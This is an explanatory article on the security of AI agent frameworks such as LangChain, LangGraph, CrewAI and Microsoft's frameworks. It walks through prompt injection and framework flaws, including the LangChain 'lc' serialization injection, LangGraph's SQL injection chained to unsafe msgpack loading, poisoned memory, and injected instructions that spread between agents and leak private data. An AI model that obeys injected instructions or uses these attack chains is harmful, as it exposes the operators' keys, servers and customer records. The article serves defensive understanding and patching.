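# Security of AI agent frameworks: how the libraries beneath enterprise and commercial agents are attacked, fixed and reviewed

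## What an agent framework does and who depends on it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out, for instance by looking up a record or sending an email. An agent framework is a software library that runs the loop connecting the model to its tools, memory and users. A developer who uses LangChain, CrewAI or Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) writes the agent's instructions and the functions specific to their company. The library calls the model, parses its replies, stores the conversation and hands work from one agent to another.

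Because many agents share a framework's code, a bug in the part that reloads saved conversations can harm every agent that runs the affected version, whereas a bug in one shop's refund function harms only that shop. Shahar Tal, head of agentic security innovation at the security company Check Point, drew this contrast in a podcast interview, Claroty's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, arguing that earlier attacks needed a badly made tool while a flaw in the framework comes "out of the box". Some framework flaws affect fewer users. *From SQLi to RCE*, by Tal's colleague Porat (2026), describes flaws in LangGraph, a library for agents that keep state over many steps, which threatened only teams that used certain storage components and exposed a search filter to users.

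### One turn of a support agent

An online shop might use an agent for customer support. A customer types into the chat window that order 4417 has not arrived and asks for a refund. The shop's web server passes the message and an identifier for the conversation to the framework. The framework then loads what it saved earlier for that conversation, such as previous messages and the results of past lookups.

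It then assembles the prompt, the full text sent to the model. The prompt contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any help pages found by a search, the new message, and each tool's name, purpose and arguments. Markers in the text separate the developer's rules from the customer's words. The model is trained to give the rules more weight, but the software doesn't enforce this.

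Next the framework sends the prompt to the model, usually over the internet to a provider, with a secret key that identifies the shop's account. The reply may be plain text for the customer, in which case the turn is nearly over. Or it may contain a tool call, a structured request that specifies a function and its arguments. Here the tool call specifies `look_up_order` and the order number, 4417.

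The framework, not the model, carries out the request. It parses the request, finds the function that the developer registered under that name, converts the arguments into program values and runs the function with whatever permissions the shop gave the server process. It then adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. If the database shows that the parcel went missing, the model's second reply may be a call to `issue_refund`. The developer may have added a check here that holds a large refund until an employee approves it. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and the framework passes that reply to the customer.

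Throughout a run, the framework saves the agent's state. In LangGraph, a component called the checkpointer stores the state at each step so that the developer can resume, inspect or rewind the run. For example, if the server restarts while a refund is waiting overnight for approval, the agent can resume from the stored copy.

Other frameworks use other names for much the same parts. LangGraph expresses an agent as a graph of steps, CrewAI as a crew with tasks, and OpenAI's Agents SDK as agents that hand work to each other. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that analyses agents' source code. The tool uses rules for 143 programming constructs to reduce five frameworks to six kinds of component: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (the tools and packaged skills an agent can use), memory, and control policies such as the approval check.

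Their worked example shows why such programs are hard to review. One agent can search the web and hand over to a second agent, which can send email once someone approves. No line of the program calls the email function from the search function. Instead, the framework creates the route between them by combining two separate declarations. A reviewer can work out which routes are possible, but which one a given run takes depends on the model's output.

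### Model, tool server and finished product

The framework is separate from the model. Version 1.0 of Microsoft Agent Framework, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 3 April, connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and to Ollama, which runs models on a local machine. A team that switches models keeps the same framework code, including its bugs.

The framework is also separate from tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to many agents, commonly through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server's author has to fix bugs in how the server handles requests, but bugs in how the framework handles the server's responses have to be fixed in the framework.

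Finished coding agents such as Claude Code are another category. Wang and colleagues excluded them, along with low-code builders such as Dify, because their study covered source code that developers write on a framework. However, a preview feature in Microsoft Agent Framework lets a developer run Claude Code or GitHub Copilot as one agent in a larger workflow. The framework code around the coding agent then matters as much as it does in any other agent.

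### Terms for flaws and repairs

Prompt injection is text that an attacker puts where a model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The customer who complained about order 4417 might attach a PDF with a line in tiny type that tells the agent to refund every order on the account. Remote code execution, which is more serious, lets an attacker run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. On the shop's server, they could use it to copy the customer database without any help from the model.

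A reported flaw usually receives a CVE, a public identifier that scanners and notices use to refer to the same vulnerability. CVE-2025-67644, for example, is a flaw in LangGraph's checkpointer for the SQLite database. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a server, without a login or any action by a user, typically scores 9.8. The score describes the flaw in general, so a flaw rated 9.8 may pose little danger to an agent that never runs the faulty component.

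A security advisory is a public notice that lists the versions a flaw affects and the version that fixes it. For CVE-2025-67644, the fix is to update the package `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` to 3.0.1 or later. Scanners depend on these notices. Tal criticized one vendor for fixing critical flaws without an advisory, because a team on an older version would never find out about them.

Developers install these libraries from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The command `pip install crewai` fetches CrewAI from PyPI, along with other packages that CrewAI needs. A package that arrives without the developer having chosen it is a transitive dependency. One example is `crewai-core`, which holds utilities that CrewAI's main package and command-line tool share, and which users do not normally install themselves (LaLonde, 2026, *crewai-core*).

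### The main frameworks

LangGraph extends LangChain, and the same company maintains both. CrewAI contains no LangChain code. CrewAI's *Fast and Flexible Multi-Agent Automation Framework* describes it as a Python library written from scratch, in which "crews" of agents divide up a task and "flows" fix the order of steps. According to Google's *Agent Development Kit (ADK)*, ADK works best with Google's Gemini models but also works with others, and it has Java and Go versions. Google (2026) released version 2.15.1 for Python on 25 November.

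Microsoft has three agent frameworks and is replacing two of them, Semantic Kernel and AutoGen, with the third, Agent Framework. Semantic Kernel offered content moderation, monitoring and stable connections to company systems, while AutoGen, from Microsoft Research, offered experimental ways for several agents to work together. Microsoft (2025) introduced Agent Framework that October to combine the two. It told Semantic Kernel users to think of the new framework as "Semantic Kernel v2.0", and promised to keep supporting Semantic Kernel, including with security fixes, for at least one year after Agent Framework's general availability. Counted from Agent Framework's version 1.0, that support runs until at least April 2027.

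AutoGen's position is less clear, and teams still using it cannot be sure who would write the next fix or how quickly. In VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, Microsoft promised that both older frameworks would keep receiving security patches. The later README of Microsoft's *AutoGen* describes the project as "community managed going forward". The latest release listed for Microsoft's *AutoGen AgentChat* (2025), its main package for beginners, is version 0.7.5, dated 30 September 2025.

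The PyPI package called `autogen` comes from AG2, a separate volunteer project that also grew out of AutoGen. Someone who matches an AutoGen advisory to a package by name alone may therefore check the wrong software.

Most of the download counts in the table come from pepy.tech, which counts PyPI downloads, for the packages *langchain*, *langgraph*, *google-adk* and *pyautogen*. The *pyautogen* count understates use of Microsoft's AutoGen because the package is only a stand-in that points to it. The JavaScript figure is ecosyste.ms' count for *@langchain/langgraph*. The CrewAI figure comes from PT-Edge (2026), a third-party index and the weakest of these sources. Microsoft gave no download count when it announced version 1.0 of Agent Framework.

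| Framework | Maker | Languages | Used for | Status | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | LangChain | Python, JavaScript | General building blocks for applications on language models | Active; 1.4.8 on 2 November 2026 | pepy.tech: 159.0 million, early November 2026 |
| LangGraph | LangChain | Python, JavaScript | Agents with saved state and many steps | Active; 1.2.22 on 14 November 2026 | pepy.tech: 61.4 million, November 2026; ecosyste.ms: 8.8 million for JavaScript, May 2026 |
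| CrewAI | CrewAI | Python | Teams of agents with assigned roles | Active | PT-Edge: 6.3 million, April 2026 |
| ADK | Google | Python, Java, Go | General agents, tuned for Gemini | Active; 2.15.1 on 25 November 2026 | pepy.tech: 10.0 million, early November 2026 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Microsoft | .NET, Python | Company agents and fixed workflows | Active; 1.0 on 3 April 2026 | – |
| Semantic Kernel | Microsoft | .NET, Python | Earlier company agents | Maintenance; security fixes continue | – |
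| AutoGen | Microsoft | Python | Experiments with several agents | Maintenance; no new features | pepy.tech: 0.3 million for `pyautogen`, mid-2026 |

### Why downloads are not users

These numbers count file downloads, and much of that traffic is automatic. Many software teams rebuild and test their programs after every change, and each rebuild may download the framework again; pepy.tech includes these downloads in its totals. Some organisations also keep mirrors, which are full copies of PyPI. As PyPI Stats explains, these download every new release of every package, whether or not anybody uses it. Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* gives a query that counts only downloads through pip, the standard installer. This excludes mirrors but still includes automatic rebuilds that use pip.

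ADK shows how much download counts can differ from the number of people using a framework. In mid-2026 pepy.tech's *google-adk* showed 28.6 million downloads in 30 days, nearly half of all its downloads up to then. By early November the 30-day figure was 10.0 million. A change in a few large automated systems would explain the drop more easily than two-thirds of ADK's users leaving within half a year. LangChain 0.1.11 still drew 9.9 million downloads in a quarter, long after the library had moved past version 1.0, which also suggests automated downloading.

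Transitive dependencies inflate the totals again. pepy.tech lists 158.0 million downloads of `langchain-core` in 30 days, almost the same as for `langchain`, which installs it. Tal put LangChain at about 300 million a month, which is close to the sum of the two packages, but that sum would count many installations twice.

Download counts can also understate use. If a bank downloads LangGraph once into a private store and runs two hundred agents from that copy, the count rises by one.

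Public source code gives a second, rougher measure. Wang and colleagues found 5,399 Python projects on GitHub that use one of the five frameworks they studied. LangChain and LangGraph accounted for 3,823 of them, CrewAI for 947, OpenAI's Agents SDK for 442, LlamaIndex for 146 and Semantic Kernel for 41. LangChain and LangGraph together lead CrewAI by about four to one in this count, while `langchain` alone leads by about twenty-five to one in downloads, though the two sets of figures are seven months apart. Both measures give the same order, but they differ too much to establish the size of the lead. The search did not cover ADK, AutoGen or Microsoft Agent Framework, and companies seldom publish the agents they run on their own data.

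### Who controls the agent

An organisation builds a homegrown agent on a framework and runs it for itself. A vendor sells a commercial agent as a product or service, perhaps built on the same framework. The shop's support agent could be either, and the customer would see no difference, but the difference is large for the people who have to respond to an advisory. In a third, intermediate arrangement, the organisation writes the agent and the framework's maker hosts it.

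| | Framework version | Credentials | Hosting | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homegrown agent | The organisation chooses | The organisation stores all keys | The organisation's own or rented servers | The organisation upgrades and redeploys |
| Commercial agent | The vendor chooses and may not disclose it | The vendor holds the model keys; the customer grants access to its data | Usually the vendor's servers | The vendor, on its own schedule |
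| Homegrown agent on the maker's hosting | The organisation chooses for its own code; the maker chooses for the platform | The organisation's keys sit on the maker's platform | The maker's servers | Shared, with a split that depends on the service |

A team that builds its own agent controls it but also has to secure and maintain it. CrewAI's standard project template, for instance, keeps the keys for the model and for web search in a file named `.env` next to the agent's code, so anyone who can read the project folder on the server can read the keys. Many teams also pin the framework to one exact version so that an update cannot break the agent, but they then don't get security fixes until someone changes the pin.

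The buyer of a commercial agent does none of this work and knows little about the framework inside it. The buyer cannot tell whether a LangGraph advisory affects them unless the vendor discloses which framework the agent uses, for example in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components. Some products fit more than one category in the table's hosting column. CrewAI sells a management suite, AMP, that runs either in the cloud or on the customer's own premises. If it runs on the customer's premises, the customer's staff may have to install the vendor's updates.

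Framework makers increasingly offer hosting themselves. LangChain runs LangSmith Deployment, and Microsoft offers hosted agents in its Foundry service, which were still in preview when Microsoft's *From Local to Production* (2026) described them in April. After Porat's LangGraph findings, teams that hosted LangGraph themselves with the SQLite or Redis checkpointer had to check their set-up and upgrade. LangSmith Deployment was never vulnerable because it stores state in PostgreSQL, but a flaw in code common to both kinds of hosting would have affected its customers too.

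## How untrusted text reaches the framework's own code

Researchers who study prompt injection usually ask whether an attacker's text can make a model misuse a tool, such as the shop's `issue_refund`. Porat and Tal asked what the same text can do to the framework beneath the agent. A framework parses, saves and reloads whatever the model writes, and a bug in that code can give an attacker control of the whole server. Their argument for treating frameworks as a target in their own right depends on five premises, some better supported than others.

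### The argument, premise by premise

Agents have to read text written by strangers. A support agent, for example, needs to read customers' messages and attachments to be useful. Web pages, code repositories, support tickets, emails and PDFs can all carry instructions meant for the agent rather than for a person, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out.

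That text can steer the model, because no software enforces a separation between the developer's rules and everyone else's words. An article from O'Reilly, a technical publisher, contrasts this with an operating system, where the hardware keeps the core separate from ordinary programs. In August 2025, the security writer Bruce Schneier judged that no agent system was secure against prompt injection (quoted in Willison, 2025). Tal is more hopeful and told Claroty that some of the internal defences in recent models are now "quite reliable". But an attacker can keep rewording a message, so a defence that stops most attempts may still eventually fail.

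The model's output then enters framework code that treats it as trusted. Most of the argument depends on this premise, because otherwise a steered model could do only what its tools allow. In a post on flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft (2026) likewise attributes the vulnerability to how the framework and tools trust the model's output, since the model is meant to turn language into tool arguments.

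CVE-2025-68664, a flaw in LangChain's core package, let untrusted text reach the framework's own code. LangChain labels the objects it saves with a reserved key, `lc`, so that it can recognise and rebuild them later. Until December 2025, its save functions did nothing about outside data that already contained the key. An attacker could steer the model into writing an `lc` structure in a metadata field of its reply. When LangChain saved and reloaded the field, it would build the object the attacker had described. In a post for Cyata explaining the flaw, Porat (2025) called model output "an untrusted input". According to Tal, the request that triggers the flaw looks fairly innocent, so a prompt-injection filter may let it pass.

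Every agent that runs the faulty code shares the flaw. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) covers 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects and reports 63,243 publicly deployed applications with remotely exploitable flaws. Those projects include programs for serving models and caching queries, so the figures don't measure agent frameworks alone. An agent can be affected even if it uses none of these frameworks itself. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI has its own loop, but Vaughan (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, warns that it may connect to a tool server built on LangGraph, and that server runs outside Codex's sandbox.

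Agents also hold valuable credentials. According to Check Point, an attacker who compromised a LangGraph server would find keys for the model provider, every past conversation, customer and billing records from connected systems, and a way into the company's internal network. An attacker who can run code on the server can also bypass the agent's rules. In the shop, a large refund requested by the model waits for an employee's approval, but the attacker's program could take the payment key and call the payment service directly. The damage depends on which keys the shop gave the agent, so an operator can do more to weaken this premise than any of the others.

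### The Check Point study

Porat and Tal did the work over about a year, starting at Cyata, a startup that Check Point acquired partway through. Porat first looked for operations that would be dangerous if an attacker controlled their input, such as rebuilding saved objects, and then worked backwards to find how an attacker could control it. In LangChain, the mistake was a missing step in the code that saves data, not in the code that reloads it, and it had gone unnoticed for two and a half years.

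On 5 August 2026 the pair presented their results at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas, under the title "No Tools Required: Post-Injection Exploitation Across AI Agent Frameworks". They claim that an attack can succeed even if the developer has given the agent no tools.

The list of frameworks varies a little with the source. The security company Straiker, in a preview of the talk, listed LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. Coverage after the talk listed LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and ADK. Tal's own list for Claroty leaves out AutoGen and adds Cloudflare's Code Mode, in which agents act by writing code that Cloudflare's servers run. AutoGen's part in the study is the least clear, and Vaughan marks the details of its flaws as pending.

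Security engineers have known these bug classes for decades. Insecure deserialization, which the pair found in several frameworks, lets stored data determine which objects a program builds. Server-side request forgery makes a server send requests to an address the attacker picks. Path traversal uses a crafted file name to reach outside the intended folder. A use-after-free bug makes a program use memory it has already released. Tal said most of the repairs were simple, such as adding a missing check or correcting a calculation.

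Published counts of the vulnerabilities differ. According to *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026), The Register's report on the talk, "Prompt injection isn't the bug, AI agent frameworks are", covered eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks. Tal later told Claroty that he and Porat had reported 21 findings and received 12 CVEs. Two of the eleven, in Microsoft Agent Framework and ADK, had no CVE as of 6 August, although the title of Vaughan's post calls all eleven CVEs. If each of the others had one, the talk covered nine CVEs.

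Tal's totals cover the whole project, including the Cloudflare work, which the pair presented in a separate talk that Forkast summarised. The Cloudflare flaws help explain the 21 findings but not the 12 CVEs, because Cloudflare issued none. The extra CVEs probably belong to flaws the pair left out of the talk, or to flaws with more than one identifier. Porat's LangChain report, for example, led to a second CVE for the JavaScript version. His write-ups cover five of the 12 CVEs, two in LangChain and three in LangGraph.

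Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, puts the bounties at $17,133.70. That is the sum of $10,000 from Microsoft, $3,133.70 from Google and $4,000 from LangChain, so it leaves out anything Cloudflare paid. LangChain's programme had previously paid at most $125 for a finding. Payments that small gave outside researchers little financial reason to spend months on the core library.

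### From a steered model to running code

Porat and Tal call their method post-injection exploitation. The attacker first steers a model by prompt injection, then uses the model's output to trigger a flaw in the framework's own code. Prompt injection is only the means of delivery here. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker (2025) argues that this is true of most injection reports, and that treating the injection as the root cause leads developers to fix the wrong thing first.

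One of the three routes Vaughan describes from the talk is delayed execution. Suppose an attacker chats with the shop's agent on Monday and gets it to produce data that the framework saves with the conversation. When an employee rewinds that conversation on Thursday to see what went wrong, the framework reloads the saved state and the attacker's data runs as code on the server. The flaw in Microsoft Agent Framework worked this way, with one user planting the data and another user's rewind triggering it. Someone who investigated only Thursday's messages would find nothing suspicious.

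Untrusted text can also spread between agents. The shop might have one agent that summarizes emails about returns for a second agent that handles refunds. If the developer filters what customers write but not what the first agent writes, hostile content can reach the second agent. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes a demonstration in which an instruction injected through an email made an assistant copy it, along with private data, into new messages, which the recipients' assistants then processed. The demonstration is good evidence that hostile text can travel between agents, but the text spread because models followed it, without any bug in a framework.

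An attacker can also write to the agent's long-term memory, which survives restarts and supplies text to later conversations. *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers* (Leong, 2026) tested such attacks on nine open-source models in 5,040 runs. The agent retrieved documents containing instructions, stored those instructions, and carried them out in a later session. Four of the six defences tested left the attacks' success rate about the same. These attacks also acted on the model, so an attacker would still need a flaw in how the framework loads or uses a poisoned memory to turn it into remote code execution.

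### Flaws that need no steered model

Some of the study's findings don't involve prompt injection. To attack LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer, an attacker puts a crafted search filter in an ordinary request to the application. The model never has to read the filter, so a perfect defence against prompt injection would not stop the attack. The flaw in CrewAI's PDF reader takes effect when the agent opens a hostile document, before the model reads any of the text.

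Older agents had both kinds of flaw. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) examines five CVEs in AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent. In one, a hostile web page steers the model into overwriting a configuration file, which takes effect at the next restart. In another, control characters pass through the agent as plain data and change what the operator's screen shows, so the operator may approve a command without seeing what it is. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly distinguishes between "LLM-in-the-loop" and "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerabilities in a dataset of 116 flaws.

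| Flaw | How the attacker's data arrives | Does the attacker have to steer the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework, saved sessions | In content saved after a prompt injection | Yes |
| Semantic Kernel, search filter | In an argument that the model writes | Yes |
| LangChain core, `lc` key | Usually in the model's reply | Usually, though a user's own data can also contain the key |
| LangGraph, SQLite checkpointer | In a filter sent to the application | No |
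| CrewAI, PDF reader | In a document that the agent opens | No |

A company can use the distinction to judge whether a prompt filter could have stopped an attack, but it matters less to the people who repair the framework. Microsoft advises developers to treat any tool argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it, and code that follows this rule is safe whether or not someone has steered the model.

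### How new the attack surface is

Microsoft compares these bugs to those of early web applications, which passed users' input straight into database queries. Such flaws have been found in language-model software since at least 2023. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) cites research that found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, 12 of which allowed remote code execution. The same research tested 51 applications and found 17 that attackers could exploit through prompt injection. *Agent Audit* (2026) lists two LangChain CVEs from 2023, both in components that ran code written by the model.

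*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) therefore exaggerates, at least for frameworks in general, in stating that nobody had analysed the security of the code between a model's inputs and outputs, though few people had. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Two-thirds dealt with attacks on what the model reads, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, while 4.7% dealt with tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escapes.

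How attackers reach the code has changed more than the bugs they exploit. Tal said that attackers once needed an exposed API or an open port, but can now talk to a chatbot that the company built for the public. The model also rewrites what it reads, so a scan of customers' messages for known attack strings may find none, because the dangerous string first appears in the model's reply. This seems the best reason to call the attack surface new, though it doesn't apply to flaws like LangGraph's, where the attacker's filter goes directly to the application.

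Web servers have always held passwords, but an agent often needs broader access to be useful, covering email, customer records and payments at once. The risk from shared code has hardly changed, since a flaw in a popular web library also reaches every site that uses it. Agent frameworks have had less time to mature. Tal contrasted them with browsers and web frameworks, which people took three decades to learn to trust.

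The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief that agents pose "a new class of security challenges" that existing security frameworks were not designed for. But its chief example is an agent that acts outside its intended scope, which is a different problem from a parser that runs an attacker's code. Tal told Claroty, "I don't think anything changed in the threat model", and recommended the familiar measures of using current versions, granting few privileges and having several layers of defence.

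### How often the conditions are met

Many of these flaws need a particular set-up, as people often point out in reply to such findings. The LangGraph attack worked only against certain self-hosted set-ups. The Semantic Kernel search flaw required one storage component, although its default settings were enough. Microsoft Agent Framework was still a preview when the pair reported its flaw.

Microsoft (2026) found that a web page opened by a browsing agent could exploit AutoGen Studio, a prototyping tool for AutoGen, to start programs on the developer's computer. The faulty code never appeared in a PyPI release. It affected only developers who had built the tool from its GitHub source during a limited period and who ran a browsing agent on the same machine. AutoGen's download count is therefore almost useless for estimating how many people were at risk.

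Tal's strongest claim, made to Claroty, is that an attacker could have used LangChain's `lc` flaw to execute code remotely on any agent that relied on the library. The flaw was widespread and serious, but Porat's post for Cyata doesn't support the claim that any agent could be attacked this way. It lists 12 vulnerable flows, including message history, some caches and an older version of event streaming; the newer version was safe. The proven harm was the theft of secrets, such as keys stored in the server's environment variables. Code execution needed a further step, and as of December 2025 Porat had not confirmed a way to cause it through reloading alone.

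Only agents set up in particular ways were exposed, and neither Porat nor Microsoft estimated how many deployed agents were. A team may also find it hard to tell whether its own agent was exposed. Several of LangChain's 12 flows ran inside ordinary features, so a developer could have been using the reloading function without ever calling it directly. Porat advised against relying on a quick review of the code and told teams to assume they were exposed until they had upgraded.

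## Saved state that can turn into running code

The checkpoints that LangGraph saves during a run may include messages, tool results, dates, amounts and objects of classes that the application's developers wrote. To resume the run, the framework has to turn the stored bytes back into objects. In LangChain, LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework, the code that did this conversion let stored data control which objects the program would create and, in some cases, what code it would run.

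### Writing a record out and reading it back

Serialization turns objects in a program's memory into text or bytes that a disk or database can hold, and deserialization does the reverse. For the refund on order 4417, the agent might save this record in JSON, a common text format:

```
{"order": 4417, "refund": 32.5, "approved": false, "asked_on": "2026-11-03"}
```

A program that reads this line gets two numbers, a false value and a piece of text. JSON has no way to express a command or the name of a function to call. Someone who tampers with the file can change the refund to 3,250, but reading the file won't run any code.

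The last field shows why framework developers want more than this. The agent had a date in memory and gets back a piece of text, because JSON has no dates, and someone has to write code to convert it. An agent's state can contain dozens of such types. A convenient solution is to save, next to each value, the name of whatever can rebuild it. An exact decimal amount might look like this:

```
["decimal", "Decimal", "32.50"]
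```

The loader imports Python's `decimal` module, finds `Decimal` in it and calls it with the text `32.50` to recreate the original amount. A loader written this way does the same with any module and name. Python uses the same syntax to create an object and to call a function, and its standard library includes functions that run text as an operating system command. An attacker who can write the module, name and text entries can therefore run a command on the server.

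Pickle, Python's built-in format, is dangerous for the same reason. LangGraph turns it off by default and normally uses MessagePack (msgpack), a binary format that is faster and more compact than JSON. Plain msgpack holds only data, but developers can define extension types, each with a numeric code, and supply a function that rebuilds them. LangGraph's function rebuilt objects from a module, a name and an argument, as in the `Decimal` example, so the danger came from LangGraph's addition to the format.

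### From a search filter to a command

The attack Porat found in LangGraph starts in the SQLite checkpointer, which keeps checkpoints in a database table. Each row contains identifiers for the conversation and the checkpoint, the saved bytes, the name of their format, and metadata such as a user's name. `get_state_history()` retrieves earlier checkpoints and accepts a filter on the metadata.

Suppose the shop has a page for searching an agent's history, and the page sends the server both the field to search by and the value to look for. For the field `user_id` and the value `alice`, LangGraph would build a condition much like this one:

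```
json_extract(metadata, '$.user_id') = ?
```

The question mark is a bound parameter. The database receives `alice` separately and treats it as data, whatever characters it contains. LangGraph handled the value this way but pasted the key, `user_id`, directly into the query text. If the key contains a single quotation mark, the quoted part ends early and the database reads the rest of the key as part of the query. This SQL injection vulnerability is tracked as CVE-2025-67644.

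The injection is harmful even without a second flaw. GitHub's advisory *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025) gives an example in which the injected condition is always true, so the query returns every checkpoint in the database. In the shop, someone searching for their own conversations could read everyone else's.

Porat used the injection to add a row that wasn't in the table to the query's results. SQL's `UNION` operator appends the results of a second query to those of the first, and the second query can list made-up values. This lets an attacker make the database return a fake checkpoint, with bytes of their choice in one column and `msgpack` as the format in another.

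LangGraph deserialized each row as the application went through the results. When it reached the fake checkpoint, its msgpack function read the module, name and argument the attacker had supplied, imported the module and called the named function with that argument. This unsafe loading is CVE-2026-28277. A request for the conversation's history was enough to trigger it, without anyone resuming the conversation.

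As morphic points out, the fake row exists only in the query's results. An investigator who searched the checkpoint table afterwards would not find it, and opening the database in read-only mode would not have prevented the attack.

### Conditions for the attack

The attack required a self-hosted server with the SQLite checkpointer and an application that let untrusted users choose the filter's keys. A page that always searched by `user_id` and let people type only the value was safe from this injection.

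LangSmith Deployment uses PostgreSQL and does not let customers configure their own checkpointer, so they could not reach the faulty code. Porat also found a smaller weakness in both the PostgreSQL and SQLite checkpointers, which inserted some integers, such as the limit on results, directly into queries. Python doesn't enforce declared types at runtime, so text could arrive where the code expected a number. LangChain fixed this too, although GitHub's advisory does not count the result limit as a vulnerability, because an attack would work only if an application passed on untrusted input without checking it.

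The same advisory suggests that people who can choose filter keys probably already have legitimate access to the checkpoint database. That may be true of an internal debugging page, but the full attack lets them run commands on the server, which is much more than permission to read saved conversations. Check Point also warns that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication. A team that doesn't add its own may be exposing the history function to anyone who can reach the server.

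LangGraph's maintainers described the msgpack flaw as less urgent, calling it a "post-exploitation" issue in GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026). By this they mean that an attacker must already be able to write to the checkpoint store, and they know of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. Porat's attack, however, uses a forged query result instead of write access. The SQLite fix from three months earlier breaks this attack chain, so the maintainers' assessment is reasonable for servers that had installed it but not for servers that hadn't.

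### The Redis variant

CVE-2026-27022 is a similar injection in the checkpointer for Redis, another database. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27022 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the package put both filter keys and filter values into search queries without escaping them. Porat mentions only the keys, but the values matter to developers because a page that fixes the key and lets users choose any value would be safe with SQLite but not with Redis.

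Other sources don't support the statement in Check Point's summary that attackers could exploit the chain with either checkpointer, and so run code through Redis too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) lists the Redis package under npm, so it is JavaScript, whereas the unsafe msgpack function is Python code. The severity rating in OSV's *RediSearch Query Injection in @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (2026) lists a high risk to confidentiality and none to integrity or availability, which fits an attacker who reads other people's checkpoints, not one who controls the server. Porat's own post presents the Redis flaw as a parallel issue and builds the chain from the other two.

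### The earlier JSON flaw in LangGraph

Porat reported all three flaws on 19 November 2025. Two weeks earlier, LangGraph's maintainers had published a fix for CVE-2025-64439, another flaw in the same loading code. An attacker could exploit that flaw without access to the database.

GitHub's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025) explains the cause. Older versions of LangGraph switched from msgpack to JSON when msgpack could not save something, such as text containing an unpaired surrogate, a character code that is valid only as half of a pair. LangGraph saved objects in JSON as records with the key `lc` set to 2, the type `constructor`, and the location of the class or function to call. A record from a user could contain the same keys. The loader could not distinguish it from one of LangGraph's own, so it called whatever function the record specified.

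The advisory demonstrates this in two runs of an agent. In the first, one field of the agent's state holds the attacker's record and another holds text with an unpaired surrogate, so LangGraph saves everything as JSON. The second run contains only a harmless greeting, but the attacker's command runs when LangGraph reloads the earlier state to continue the conversation.

A shop customer couldn't do this just by typing the record into the chat, because LangGraph would save and load the message as text. The application would have to store structured data that the customer had influenced, such as the parsed arguments of a tool call, and the bad character would have to be in the same saved state. These conditions are more common than a public search page with user-chosen keys, though the advisory has no estimate of how many applications met them.

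Msgpack's loading code called functions as freely as the JSON code did, and it went unfixed for four more months. It was harder to reach because msgpack marks extension types with their own codes, and LangGraph never adds one when it saves a user's record as ordinary data. An attacker therefore had to supply the stored bytes directly, whereas in JSON mode LangGraph itself turned the attacker's data into a dangerous record.

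### LangGrinch

LangChain's core package had a similar flaw in how it handled its own records, which have an `lc` key set to 1. Porat reported the flaw, which he named LangGrinch, on 4 December 2025, according to *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure* (Paganini, 2025). LangChain published the fix for CVE-2025-68664 on 23 December.

LangChain's two saving functions, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, did not escape dictionaries that contained an `lc` key. Escaping means marking special text as ordinary data so that a program doesn't act on it later.

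One kind of `lc` record stands for a secret and contains the name of an environment variable, so a program can save a connection to a model without writing the key into the file. By default, the loader used to replace the record with the variable's value. If an attacker planted such a record, the shop's model key would be in the conversation data once LangChain had saved and reloaded the record. To steal the key, the attacker would still need a way to see that data, such as the application sending it back to the browser.

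Other `lc` records describe objects to build. LangChain already limited these objects to classes from three of its own packages, according to GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025). The limit excluded Python's functions for running commands, but an attacker could still choose a permitted class and its settings, and some of those classes make network calls or work with files as soon as a program creates an object from them.

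The dangerous data here came from LangChain's own saving function, whereas developers are used to distrusting files from strangers. Porat told TechTime (*Cyata Uncovers LangChain Flaw That Puts AI Agents at Risk*) that in agents' continuous workflows "what goes out can come back in under a different identity".

### Which of these flaws ran code

Porat, in the June post, and Tal, in the later interview, seem to disagree about whether JSON could lead to code execution, but they were probably talking about different software.

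When Porat reviewed the formats that LangGraph's loader accepted, he set JSON aside, saying that his LangGrinch research had covered it and that it "does not lead to code execution". This is wrong for versions of `langgraph-checkpoint` before 3.0.0, so teams still on version 2 should not rely on it. GitHub's advisory on the JSON flaw in those versions includes a demonstration that runs a command. Porat's remark is consistent with the versions available when he reported his findings, because the maintainers had restricted the JSON route by then.

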